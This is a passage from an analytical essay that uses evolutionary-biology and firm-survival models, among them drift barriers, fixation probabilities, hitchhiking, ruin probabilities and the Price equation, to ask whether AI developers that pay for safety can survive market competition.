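Humans and mice are a good example. *Evidence for Widespread Degradation of Gene Control Regions in Hominid Genomes* cites typical estimates of effective population size between 10,000 and 30,000 for humans and chimpanzees, and calculates 450,000 to 810,000 for the house mouse. If a mutation lowers fitness by one part in 100,000, its disadvantage multiplied by effective population size is at most 0.3 in humans but at least 4.5 in mice. Selection would hardly affect the mutation in humans and would usually remove it in mice.

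The biologist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022) write in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* that selection cannot eradicate a harmful variant unless its disadvantage exceeds the power of drift. In a population whose members carry one copy of each gene, which is the better comparison for firms, that power is one divided by the effective population size. If the effective size equals the number of firms, the barrier is 33 per cent for three firms, 25 per cent for four and 17 per cent for six. A cost gap of 3 per cent is far below all of these but well above the 1 per cent barrier for a hundred firms.

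The chance of fixation falls gradually as the handicap passes the 25 per cent limit. A careful firm exactly at that limit, with a fitness of 0.75, still has a 15.4 per cent chance among four firms. Biologists devised the rule for large populations and tiny disadvantages, so the exact formula is safer for a handful of firms. The rule is mainly useful here for showing that the handicaps that matter are in the tens of per cent.

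The biological evidence for the drift barrier is good but disputed. Lynch and colleagues gathered maximum growth rates for nearly 1,000 species. Among animals and other complex-celled organisms that feed on others, the rate falls roughly with the fifth root of body mass, so a creature 32 times as heavy gains weight about half as fast in proportion to its size. They hypothesize that larger organisms have accumulated many mutations that each slow growth slightly, because their effective populations are smaller. They argue that the usual explanations, based on physical limits, predict a steeper decline than the data show.

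Mutation rates are the more familiar test. Most mutations do harm, so selection should lower the mutation rate until further reductions are too small to matter, and it should lower the rate further in larger populations. According to *Wanted*, a paper on biological noise, the pattern across cellular life fits this well. But *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimated this limit for a range of species and found actual mutation rates well above it in every one. In baker's yeast the rate was more than 3,000 times the estimate. Something other than drift may therefore keep mutation rates up. This dispute is about one trait and doesn't challenge the fixation formula, but it is a reason not to assume that a disadvantageous trait survived by luck just because it could have.

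Kimura also studied luck that affects every carrier of a gene at once, as a hard winter might. He let the gene's advantage vary at random between generations and found that a gene that is better on average can still disappear, even from a very large population. In his model, this can happen if twice the average advantage is smaller than the variance of the advantage. If the average advantage is 3 per cent, a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points is enough. In one of his examples, a helpful gene carried by 1 per cent of a large population has only about a 3 per cent chance of taking over, whereas with a steady advantage it would almost certainly do so. A developer faces similar luck if its customers all leave for the same reason.

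### A lone careful firm usually disappears anyway

Weak selection does not protect a firm that spends a little extra on safety. Chance alone would eliminate a lone careful firm among four 75 per cent of the time, and a fitness of 0.97 raises that risk only to 76 per cent. Cost is therefore a poor predictor of which firm disappears.

A small handicap would be very hard to detect from the outcome. A researcher would need results from roughly 11,000 four-firm industries, each followed until one type had taken over, to have a good chance of telling a 3 per cent handicap from none with a standard statistical test. There is only one frontier AI industry, so if its most careful firm fails, the failure alone will be almost no evidence that safety was too expensive, though commentators will probably say it was.

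The number of careful firms matters much more than a small difference in their costs. If two of the four firms are careful, each with a fitness of 0.97, the chance that careful firms take over the whole market is 48.5 per cent. With three, it is 73.8 per cent. Persuading a second firm to adopt the practice adds almost 25 percentage points to the practice's chance of taking over, while a subsidy that removed the first firm's entire cost gap would add about one. On this model, persuading individual firms to pay the alignment tax is worthwhile, provided the tax is small.

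### What one step means in an industry

Starting from one careful firm among four, with no difference in fitness, the Moran process takes 7.3 steps on average to reach a uniform population. Chakraborty gives the general formula for one member of a type among N:

> average number of steps = N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N−1))

For N = 4 this is 4 × 1.833, or 7.33 steps. On average, three of those steps change the number of careful firms. In almost two of the others, a firm replaces itself, which in an industry would mean that nothing happened. In the rest, a firm replaces another of its own kind.

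The average also combines two outcomes that take very different amounts of time. The process lasts 5.8 steps on average when the careful type disappears and 12 when it takes over the whole market.

A step has no fixed length in years. In the most literal reading, a step occurs when one frontier developer closes and a company run like one of the survivors replaces it. That might happen once in several years. If a step can also occur when a board adopts a rival's policy, there could be several in one year.

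The length of a step affects fitness as well as waiting time, because fitness in the Moran process is per turnover, while the cost gap is per year. Suppose each firm's place comes up for replacement every ten years on average. A firm that grows three percentage points a year more slowly than its rivals falls roughly 30 per cent behind by then, so its fitness is about 0.7, rather than the 0.97 it would be with yearly turnover. The next table applies the same conversion to other rates of turnover, for four firms and a gap of three points a year.

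| Average time before a given place comes up | Relative fitness | Chance that the careful line takes over | Average time to a uniform market if costs were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.97 | 23.9% | 2 years |
| 5 years | 0.85 | 19.3% | 9 years |
| 10 years | 0.7 | 13.5% | 18 years |
| 20 years | 0.4 | 3.9% | 37 years |

This considerably weakens the case for chance. If frontier firms rarely lose their places, there are few opportunities for luck to affect the outcome, while a steady gap of three points a year builds up until it is no longer small. Chance dominates only if places change hands quickly relative to that buildup. If each place changes hands every 20 years, the careful firm's prospects are worse than those of a firm with half its rivals' fitness in the earlier table.

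But the conversion probably overstates the power of selection, because it treats turnover as the only source of luck. A firm's revenue also rises and falls at random even while all the firms stay in business, and a single good product can make up for several years of slower growth. How much luck this adds depends on the size of the swings.

### Hitchhiking

So far the careful firm has differed from its rivals only in its safety costs. Real firms differ in many ways, and a trait can spread because the firm that has it also has some other, much larger advantage. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together, so when one gene is very useful, its neighbours spread with it whether or not they are useful.

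In *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974) estimated the effect of hitchhiking on neutral variation, meaning differences that don't affect fitness. They found that it exceeds the effect of drift in populations of a million or more, and perhaps of ten thousand or more, since large numbers weaken drift without similarly weakening hitchhiking.

Harmful genes can hitchhike too. Chun and Fay (2011), in *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome*, compared regions of the genome that showed signs of recent hitchhiking with other regions. They found less neutral variation in the hitchhiking regions but a similar number of harmful variants. They conclude that when a useful gene spreads, it eliminates some harmful variants nearby and makes others more common.

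A safety practice may likewise belong to a firm with better engineers. Suppose the engineers raise the firm's fitness by 20 per cent and the safety practice lowers it by 3 per cent. The combined fitness is 1.2 × 0.97, or 1.164, which gives the firm a 30.9 per cent chance of fixation among four firms, compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary firm with no safety costs. Dropping the practice would raise the chance only to 32.2 per cent. If the firm's engineers are instead worse than its rivals' and lower its fitness by 20 per cent, its chance is 16.4 per cent, and the practice will probably disappear for reasons that have little to do with its cost.

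Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that safety is cheap, because a good coding product could have produced that lead despite an expensive safety programme. But if engineers join a company because it takes safety seriously, they are a benefit of the safety programme and count toward its fitness. The programme is hitchhiking only if the firm would have had the same engineers without it.

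Practices can also hitchhike when people copy them. According to *Postmarital residence rules and transmission pathways in cultural hitchhiking*, pottery styles that gave no advantage spread alongside farming, which was advantageous, because people who learned one from their neighbours often picked up the other. Yeh, Fogarty and Kandler (2019) simulated the process in *Cultural linkage*. Each individual carries several practices, and links between the practices form and break at random. An individual who copies one practice also tries to copy everything linked to it. Individuals can see how well a neighbour is doing overall but not which practice is responsible. When links were common, practices could spread by hitchhiking on a beneficial one.

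AI developers are in a similar position, since nobody outside a successful company can be sure which of its practices made it successful. But linked practices can be separated, just as the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction can separate a useful gene from others inherited with it. A company's board can do this deliberately by keeping the engineers and cutting the safety programme.

### Where the comparison with firms strains

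When an AI developer closes, no existing company produces an exact copy of itself to fill the gap. Rivals may divide its customers, or a newcomer may enter with its own ideas. Even a new firm that descends from an old one may differ in the very trait at issue. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Whether firms pass on their practices faithfully enough for selection to work at all is a serious, separate question.

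The number of firms in a real industry isn't fixed either. Chakraborty's version of the Moran process allows neither mutation nor migration, so one type must eventually win and the other can never return. In a real industry, a careful newcomer can enter a market from which careful firms have vanished. If such entries are rare, the market will spend most of its time with all firms of one type and occasionally switch to the other.

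Traulsen and Hauert give the ratio of the two fixation probabilities, which here is r^(N−1). This ratio can be used to estimate the share of time when all the firms would be careful. With four firms, a fitness of 0.97 and equal numbers of careful and cheaper newcomers, that share would be about 48 per cent. With a hundred firms it would be about 5 per cent. If only one newcomer in ten were careful, it would be 9 per cent even with four firms. The supply of careful founders could therefore affect the long-run result far more than a small cost gap does.

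Changes in the number of firms also alter the strength of selection. A formula quoted in *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* implies that a helpful trait has a better chance of taking over in a growing population than in a stable one. The formula assumes a large population, so for AI firms it indicates only the direction of the effect, not its size. Cost differences should matter more when new firms enter and less when firms merge.

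The model also assumes that all firms are the same size and that a firm closes as soon as it is picked for removal. But a company with reserves as large as Anthropic's can survive a lot of bad luck before it has to close.

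## Luck and reserves in firm survival

A company usually lasts until it runs out of money and nobody will give it more. Its survival therefore depends on how its luck adds up over the years and on how much it can cover in losses from bad luck.

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) gave luck a central place in market selection three years before Friedman published his argument. Alchian wrote that when nobody can foresee the outcome of a decision, a manager cannot follow the instruction to "maximise profit". Each option has a range of possible results, and because the ranges overlap, the option that looked better may turn out worse. Survival depends only on the result: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability."

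A careful firm can pass that test. Suppose a developer takes in $10 billion a year and has costs of $8 billion before any safety work. Spending $300 million on safety cuts its profit from $2 billion to $1.7 billion, so it survives, though the test gets harder as rivals improve.

A firm can also survive market selection by luck. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by random roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer would think the travellers still driving a week later were wise. If the petrol stations were on another road, different travellers would look wise, even though none of them had changed course.

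### The coin-tossers

Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to show that long survival can be due to luck. Two million Parisians form a million pairs and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian reported that a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if their heirs took over the game, a dozen or so after a thousand years.

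These figures are slightly high. The chance that a pair is still playing after T tosses is about √(2/πT). Ten years of daily play is 105 million tosses, so the chance is 1 in 12,850, or 78 pairs out of a million. After a thousand years, about eight pairs would remain. Alchian's point still holds, because playing a hundred times as long reduces the number of remaining pairs only by a factor of ten.

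Alchian concluded that we can't infer anything about a company's quality from its surviving a hundred years unless we know how many companies started and how large and frequent their risks were. For frontier AI, the starting number includes every company that tried to build a leading model, not only the three to six that succeeded.

### Long leads

The coin-tossers illustrate what mathematicians call long leads. A random walk is a running total of independent random steps, and it is fair if each step is as likely to go up as down. Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, ask how a fair walk that starts at zero will divide ten periods between the positive and the negative side. Five and five is the least likely split, with a probability of 6 per cent, though most people expect something close to that. The walk spends all ten periods on one side with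 a probability of 35 per cent.

This happens because the steps accumulate rather than average out. A walk that goes up by one in the first period starts the second one step ahead, and its next step is as likely to extend the lead as to reduce it. If two equal firms competed this way and whichever was ahead won each year's prize, the same firm would quite often win ten years in a row.

Denrell (2004), in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, applied this to competing firms. The firms in the model have no built-in differences, but each firm's costs follow a random walk. Each firm chooses its output knowing that the price falls as total output rises. Large differences in profit are still likely to appear and last, so Denrell concluded that lasting high profits are not necessarily strong evidence that a firm was better to begin with.

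Luck can outweigh a safety cost in such a process. Suppose two firms' unit costs each drift at random with a volatility of 0.5 a year, and the careful firm also pays a fixed 0.1 per unit for safety. After one year, the careful firm has a 44 per cent chance of having the lower unit cost, safety included. After ten years the chance is 48 per cent, because the effects of luck have accumulated while the safety cost has stayed the same. If the safety cost instead rose by 0.1 every year, the chance after ten years would be 33 per cent. A lasting gap in growth rates resembles this case of a rising safety cost.

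Luck of this kind probably does not explain all lasting success. *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) compared US companies' records from 1965 to 2008 with what a simple random process would produce. According to *Chance and Competitive Advantage*, a review of this research, the results suggest that such a process cannot fully explain lasting differences between firms, and that their starting positions probably matter too.

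Denrell's model also leaves out what firms do with a lead. *The Role of Competitive Amplification in Explaining Sustained Performance Heterogeneity* (Wibbens, 2021) criticises earlier models for this and studies two firms that choose their investments with the long run in mind. If they compete through factories or staff, which can serve only so many customers, the firm behind tends to have more reason to invest, and the gap closes. The leader often has more reason to invest if they compete through technology or patents, which can serve any number of customers. Its lead is most likely to grow if the technology is expensive, becomes outdated quickly and can't be turned back into cash.

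A frontier AI model fits most of that second description, although every answer it gives uses limited computing power. Small early leads in AI may therefore grow, which could hurt a careful firm if its safety cost puts it behind. But if the yearly effect of luck is much larger than the safety cost, luck will usually determine who leads first, and investment will then extend that firm's lead. Wibbens adds that a leader that relaxes can lose its position by the same process.

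Costs can also affect a firm's market share without affecting its growth. *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* explains that once competition among a few firms has settled, those with lower costs hold larger shares but restrain their output to protect the price. Random shocks then make every firm's growth look like luck. In the earlier example, where the price margin was 12 minus total output, one careful firm among four with an extra cost of 0.1 per unit would settle at 24.2 per cent of the market, compared with 25 per cent if costs were equal. Under the replicator equation, its share would have kept shrinking. Systematic differences in growth appear mainly in an industry's early years, when firms are entering and weaker ones are leaving, and frontier AI may still be at that stage.

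### When more selection leaves worse survivors

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found in *When More Selection is Worse* that luck does not necessarily cancel out over many rounds of selection. They simulated 50 firms, each with a performance equal to its skill plus its luck. Skill was either 1 or 0, with equal probability. In every period the worst-performing tenth of the firms closed, and new firms, half of them skilled on average, replaced them.

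When firms drew new luck every period, the skilled share of the population kept rising, whatever the continuous distribution of luck. This is the usual picture of selection. In another version, each firm drew its luck once, on entry, and kept it for life. The skilled share still rose if luck followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), but under a distribution with far more extreme values, it rose at first and then fell back towards a half.

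The result depends on how likely firms are to have luck just above a given level, among those with at least that much. Statisticians call this the hazard function:

> h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x))

Let h(x) = f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where f(x) is the density of luck at level x and F(x) is the chance of luck at or below x. As the worst firms close, the performance needed to survive rises. When this threshold is c, an unskilled firm needs luck of c to survive, while a skilled firm needs only c − 1. As the threshold rises, surviving unskilled firms therefore close at a rate of h(c) and skilled ones at a rate of h(c − 1). If h always rises with x, as it does for the normal distribution, unskilled firms always close faster. If h falls beyond some point, skilled firms eventually close faster. If h becomes constant, the skilled share levels off.

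The table gives the skilled share among firms above a given bar. This share falls all the way back to its starting value only if the distribution of luck is "long-tailed", meaning that for any fixed y above zero, luck that exceeds c will almost certainly exceed c + y too, once c is large enough. The table's long-tailed example is the Cauchy distribution, which Denrell and colleagues used in their simulations.

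| Performance needed to survive | Skilled share, normal luck | Skilled share, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 53% |

A skilled firm needs luck of 9 to clear a bar of 10, and an unskilled firm needs luck of 10. If luck is normally distributed, the skilled firm is about 15,000 times as likely to clear the bar. If luck has a long-tailed distribution, their chances are 3.5 and 3.2 per cent, so clearing the bar is very weak evidence of skill.

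The decline requires four conditions at once:

1. The hazard function of luck must fall, at least from some point onwards.
2. Skill must have a limited effect, so that it can't produce the extreme results itself.
3. Luck must last. The decline also appeared in simulations where luck followed a random walk and a large enough share of firms closed each period. It appeared when 90 per cent of a firm's performance carried over to the next period, but not when 80 per cent did.
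4. The bar must keep rising because firms are competing against one another. If every firm above a fixed level survives, the skilled share never falls.

Alchian's test of positive profit gets harder to pass when a firm's rivals keep improving, as they do in frontier AI. It is less clear whether the advantage from early luck lasts there. Denrell and colleagues give the example of products that become more useful as more people use them, so that an early hit can outweigh better research for years. An early hit brings an AI developer customers, data and investors, but its model is out of date within months.

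For the careful firm, "skill" includes low costs. If the cheaper firms' advantage is a tenth of a unit instead of a whole one, and luck is long-tailed as in the table, they make up at most 52 per cent of the survivors, however high the bar for survival. These results apply to large populations. In a market of four firms where only one survives and luck is lasting and normally distributed, a careful firm with the same small handicap would survive 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent with no handicap.

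### The chance of ever running out of money

A firm can fail by running out of cash as well as by performing worse than others. Denrell, Fang and Liu describe a 1991 model by the management scholar Daniel Levinthal, in which a firm's capital follows a random walk and the firm closes when its capital falls to a lower limit. The risk of closing rises with age at first, because it takes time to lose the starting capital. It later falls, because most of the remaining firms have capital well above the limit. This pattern appears even if firms learn nothing and none is better than another.

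A firm that makes a profit on average may never run out of reserves. Suppose it starts with reserves x and keeps all its profit, which averages m a year with volatility s. Assume that the yearly swings are independent and normally distributed. To lose 10 units, the firm must first lose 5 and then lose another 5. Because the swings are independent, the second loss is as likely as the first, so the chance of ever losing 10 is the square of the chance of ever losing 5. The same reasoning applies to losses of any size, so the chance of ever losing all its reserves must be an exponential function, e^(−kx), where k is a positive constant that depends on m and s.

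The value of k follows from the rule that the chance of ruin today must equal its average after the next short interval. For normally distributed swings this requires −km + k²s²/2 = 0, so k = 2m/s². The result is

> chance of ever running out of money = exp(−2mx/s²)

If m is zero or negative, a firm without outside money is certain to go broke eventually, just as a gambler would if he kept playing a fair game against a casino with unlimited funds.

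Suppose a developer has reserves of $10 billion, a mean profit of $2 billion a year and a volatility of $5 billion. The exponent is −2 × 2 × 10/25, or −1.6, so the chance of ever failing is 20 per cent. A careful firm that spends a tenth of that profit on safety has a mean profit of $1.8 billion and a 24 per cent chance of failing. With reserves of $12 billion, the careful firm's chance of failing falls to 18 per cent.

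| Firm | Reserves ($bn) | Mean yearly profit ($bn) | Chance of ever failing | Chance of failing within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | 10 | 2.0 | 20% | 18% |
| Careful | 10 | 1.8 | 24% | 20% |
| Careful, larger reserves | 12 | 1.8 | 18% | 14% |

An extra $2 billion in the bank therefore more than makes up for the safety cost, and about $1.1 billion would be enough to match the cheaper firm. A single good funding round could provide that. Most of the risk of failure comes early, as in Levinthal's model. The cheaper firm has a 2 per cent chance of failing in its first year and a 4.5 per cent chance in its second, but a chance of under 2 per cent by its fifth.

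Lower volatility has the same effect as larger reserves. If the safety work reduces the careful firm's volatility from $5 billion to $4.5 billion by preventing some accidents and lawsuits, the firm's chance of failing falls to 17 per cent, even with only $10 billion in reserve. A cut in volatility of about 5 per cent would fully offset the effect of the safety cost on the firm's survival.

If four such firms compete, each starting with $10 billion, and exactly one fails, the chance that it is the careful one is 29 per cent. With no cost difference, it would be 25 per cent. If the careful firm started with $12 billion and the others with $10 billion, the chance would fall to 22 per cent. These figures assume that each firm's luck is independent of the others'.

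The formula understates the chance of ruin in two ways. First, it assumes that the business stays the same size, whereas a developer that doubles in size may double both its average profit and the swings around it. If its reserves stay at $10 billion, its chance of ruin then rises from 20 to 45 per cent, so a careful firm that grows fast has to keep adding to its reserves to stay as safe. Second, the formula assumes that each year's result is independent of the last. If good and bad years instead come in matching pairs, the variance per year effectively doubles, and the chance of ruin again rises to 45 per cent.

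### The firm that pays out too much

Firms usually pay some of their profit to their owners. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, with later payouts counting for less. They proved that a firm that chooses its payouts to maximise this value is certain to go bankrupt, and that the average time until it does is finite.

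Reserves insure a firm against failure, but they are worth adding to only up to a point. When a firm is nearly broke, an extra dollar in the bank is worth more than a dollar to its owners because it may save the business. As reserves grow, failure becomes less likely and the value of an extra dollar falls. At some level, which Dutta and Radner call b*, it is worth exactly a dollar, and the owners do best to withdraw everything above b*.

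Suppose the owners of the cheaper firm in the example discount the future at 10 per cent a year. The first dollar of reserves is then worth about $2.90, and b* is $13.4 billion. The firm's reserves never rise above b*. Each time they reach it, there is some chance that a run of losses will exhaust them before they reach it again, so eventually such a run will happen. If the chance were 5 per cent each time, the firm would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a hundred rounds.

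The same calculation shows how a costlier firm can outlast a cheaper one. All three firms in the next table start with $10 billion.

| Firm | Pays out everything above ($bn) | Present value of payouts ($bn) | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper, maximises payouts | 13.4 | 16.5 | 16 years |
| Careful, maximises payouts | 12.8 | 15.1 | 13 years |
| Careful, keeps larger reserves | 20.0 | 13.1 | 47 years |

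The third firm is the worst of the three for its owners and lasts by far the longest. The owners' patience also greatly affects how long a firm lasts. If the cheaper firm's owners discounted the future at 5 per cent, they would let reserves reach $20.7 billion, and the firm would last 64 years on average. It would still be certain to fail eventually, and its chance of failing within the first ten years would be at least 18 per cent, which is the chance for the same firm when it pays out nothing.

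A firm that caps its reserves at any fixed level eventually fails. To have a chance of surviving for ever, it must let them grow without limit, for example by paying out a constant amount smaller than its mean profit. If the careful firm pays out $0.8 billion a year and keeps the other $1 billion on average, it has a 55 per cent chance of never failing. But those payouts are worth only about $6 billion today, so an investor would not put in $10 billion to get them.

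### Whether investors allow it

In Dutta and Radner's analysis, a firm that does not maximise profit can still raise money from investors who care only about money, though Friedman's defenders could argue that investors would refuse to fund it. Such investors need the market rate of return, so a firm that could earn more than that has money to spare. In the example, the careful firm's payouts could be worth $15.1 billion. If investors put in $10 billion, they need payouts worth $10 billion, or 66 per cent of the total. The founders can leave their 34 per cent in the company, building up reserves that a profit-maximising firm would not have. After the point at which the profit-maximising firm would have failed, the founders can switch to small, steady payouts, and their firm may never fail.

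This requires some firms to have better prospects than investors could easily find elsewhere. If enough equally good firms compete for the same money, investors can insist on the full $16.5 billion and will fund neither the safety cost nor the extra reserves. Dutta and Radner think firms normally differ enough to leave some slack. In their model, new firms arrive every period, and the number that can survive for ever grows while profit-maximisers keep failing. After a long time, almost none of the surviving firms are profit-maximisers.

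Frontier AI firms are few and hard to copy, so the better ones probably have some financial slack. But a careful firm has to use that slack to pay for both its safety work and its larger reserves, and it may not have enough.

A better reply is that investors can rescue a good firm after a run of bad luck. Dutta and Radner assume at first that a firm with no money closes, however good its prospects. In the example, investors who put $13.4 billion into the lower-cost firm after it ran out of money would own a business worth $20 billion. They would gain from the rescue unless lawyers, bankers and lost time cost more than the $6.6 billion difference. Dutta and Radner answer that if each rescue costs more than the last, investors will eventually give up. That may be true in the very long run, but it is a weak answer for the next ten or twenty years.

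The reply supports the selection argument less than it seems to, because investors would rescue the careful firm too. Investing $12.8 billion in it would create a business worth $18 billion, a gain of $5.2 billion before any further cost of the rescue. The safety cost determines which firm survives only if that further cost is between $5.2 billion and $6.6 billion. Below that range both firms survive, and above it both close. This assumes that investors know what each firm is worth. If they know less than the managers do, they may treat a run of losses as evidence of bad management, and survival would again depend on luck.

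Dutta and Radner's theorem also depends on diminishing returns, which means each extra dollar in the business eventually earns less than the one before. Even a profit-maximising firm keeps a dollar that earns more inside the company than outside it, so the theorem describes mature companies better than developers that are still reinvesting everything. These developers are not necessarily safe, however. The model treats all capital as available to cover losses, but a company that has put its profits into chips and data centres may be worth a great deal and still be unable to pay its staff.

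Takeovers are the most serious problem for a firm that survives by saving. If the careful firm had $20 billion in reserve, a buyer could pay out about $7 billion on the first day and still have as much as a profit-maximising owner would want to keep. Dutta and Radner accept that this threat may limit how much a firm can save, but they note that a takeover is costly, partly because the buyer may lose the people who made the company valuable. This cost is probably high for an AI developer whose researchers could leave for a rival. Founders with a majority of the votes can also block a takeover.

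In Dutta and Radner's model, firms compete for investors but not for customers. When there are only four firms, though, the failure of one changes the prospects of the others. If a rival closes and higher prices raise the careful firm's mean profit from $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion, without making its profit more variable, its chance of ever failing with starting reserves of $10 billion drops from 24 to 15 per cent. It would then be safer than the lower-cost firm was at the start. Which of four similar firms fails first depends mostly on luck and reserves, so the careful firm has a good chance of being one of the three that benefit.

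## Copying between firms as a second route for selection

When firms copy one another's practices, a costly practice can disappear from an industry even if no firm ever closes, because a careful firm can survive but stop being careful. Copying also matters because of a well-known objection to applying evolution to companies at all.

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that companies hardly evolve. He was answering Perry Metzger's claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that this leaves out the important question of how much selection pressure there is.

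### The Price equation

To measure it, Yudkowsky used an equation named after the geneticist George Price. Its simplest form is

> change in the average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

Relative fitness is a member's fitness divided by the average. The covariance is the average, across members, of each member's deviation from the average fitness multiplied by its deviation from the average trait. It is negative if members with more of the trait tend to have lower fitness.

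Four equal firms again compete, with the careful one growing by 27 per cent a year and the others by 30 per cent. If the careful firm scores 1 and the others score 0, the average score, weighted by size, is the careful firm's market share. The careful firm's relative fitness is 0.983 and each rival's is 1.006. The covariance between score and relative fitness is −0.0044, so the careful firm's share falls from 25 per cent to 24.56 per cent in a year. The replicator equation gave nearly the same answer, because the two equations describe the same process for a yes-or-no trait.

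The Price equation also covers traits that vary by degree, but Yudkowsky warns against confusing covariance with correlation. Suppose every percentage point of revenue that a firm spends on safety lowers its growth by one point. Spending and growth are then perfectly correlated, whether the careful firm spends 3 points more than its rivals or 0.1 points more. But with the smaller difference, spending and growth each vary a thirtieth as much, so average spending changes about 900 times more slowly. If AI developers all spend similar amounts on safety, selection will change the average only slowly.

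Selection depends on relative rather than absolute fitness. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that saves its whole species from extinction does not become more common, because it helps members with and without the gene equally. Similarly, a developer whose safety work prevents a disaster that would have shut down the whole industry gains no market share, because it has saved its rivals too.

### How much bankruptcy can explain

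The simple equation assumes that offspring resemble their parents. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters, so small advantages can add up over many generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread. If a generation of companies lasted ten years, the same process would take more than 7,000 years. Yudkowsky estimated that companies had been through ten generations at most.

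Companies also copy themselves badly. Much of a company's character comes from its senior staff, and a spin-off does not get a copy of its parent's chief executive. If each spin-off kept half of what made its parent unusual, only a sixteenth would remain after four generations. The effects of earlier selection would fade about as fast as new selection added to them.

Selection also requires the members of a population to be replaced often. If few die and few new ones appear, the population goes through hardly any generations, even when competition is fierce. The frontier AI industry has three to six firms and few closures, so it looks much more like this than like a population of bacteria.

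Yudkowsky concedes that incompetent companies go bust, so the companies we observe are more competent than a random sample of all those ever founded. But he compares them to stars. Stars that burn longer are more likely to be visible tonight, but that doesn't make future stars burn longer. He argues that a single round of removal cannot build complicated features. People design those, and bankruptcy adds only "a handful of additional bits" of explanation. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so if one company in sixteen survives, survival supplies four bits.

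This is a strong argument against expecting market selection to design a good company, but it is much weaker as reassurance about safety, because removing a safety practice requires no design. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made this point with the example of a self-copying machine that has an off switch. A single mutation that broke the switch could be disastrous, without a long series of improvements. Likewise, going from one careful firm in four to none takes less than half a bit of selection. Bankruptcy supplies a few bits, which is easily enough, but they are spread over everything that affects a company's survival, and probably only a small share acts on a small safety cost.

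### Practices that spread without closures

Another commenter objected that companies copy successful ideas from one another without anything like biological reproduction. A participant in *The UFAI among us*, a forum discussion of whether companies resemble dangerous AI systems, also described a "massive lateral transfer of ideas between corporations". Bacteria similarly pass genes for antibiotic resistance directly to their neighbours.

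The Price equation can include this. Yudkowsky mentions that it needs a correction when traits change for reasons other than selection, and with that correction it reads

> change in the average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait) + average(relative fitness × change in each member's own trait)

Suppose the careful firm in the example drops its safety practice during the year. The first term is still −0.44 percentage points. The second is −24.56 points, because the firm now scores 0 instead of 1. Slower growth accounts for less than 2 per cent of the loss of careful practice, and a decision by the firm's board accounts for the rest.

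The board might imitate a rival, but employees and investors can also spread practices between firms. An engineer who moves between developers brings expectations about how long testing should take and who may delay a release. A fund that compares several developers can ask the slowest one why its tests take two months longer. Practices can spread in these ways without any company failing or even having a bad year. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause and named competition as a reason, although its revenue was growing very fast.

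Yudkowsky's objection doesn't rule out selection against careful practices through copying. It depends on characteristics passing mainly from parent companies to their offspring, but an existing company can adopt a rival's policy at any time.

### What a firm can identify

The economist Sidney Winter argued in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) that a firm cannot copy the cause of another firm's success unless it can identify that cause. According to Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994), Winter was trying to work out when selection would favour firms that maximise profit, and his critique is much less well known than the Friedman article it answers.

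The difficulty grows with the number of parts a company has. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) reports that in models of complex organisations, where each practice affects how well the others work, firms become much worse at finding changes that improve their performance.

Even useful practices can therefore spread slowly. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one reader said that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control even half a century after W. Edwards Deming and others began promoting it to them in the 1930s. The commenter who had called copying likely then said only that it "conceivably could be" how a good idea spreads. A forum exchange is weak evidence about American manufacturing, but this one gives some reason not to assume that firms copy every useful practice.

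A firm that cannot tell why the most successful company succeeds may copy it as a whole. It then matters who leads and for how long. Fang and Denrell (2021), in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, simulated firms that imitate the current leader. When firms start out about equally good, the lead changes hands and the others see a variety of practices. When one firm starts ahead and stays there, the others mainly copy that firm. Posen and colleagues (2020), in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*, found that copying whatever is common tends to spread bad practices under some conditions.

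A firm can hold a long lead through luck alone, as Denrell showed with random walks. If a careless developer happens to lead for five years, its rivals may conclude that carelessness works and drop practices that were costing them almost nothing. They may instead copy a careful developer's safety programme if that firm has the lucky run. Copying the leader can therefore spread a lucky firm's practices across the whole industry, and a small cost gap has little influence on which practices spread.

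Winter's objection is weaker for safety practices than it seems, because dropping a cost is easier than copying a skill. A board may not know why a rival is ahead, but it can see what its own safety testing costs and how many weeks it adds. The benefits are harder to see because they are often things that didn't happen, such as an accident or a researcher's resignation. A firm that acts only on what it can measure will tend to cut safety too far, even where safety pays for itself.

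### Models of a race between AI developers

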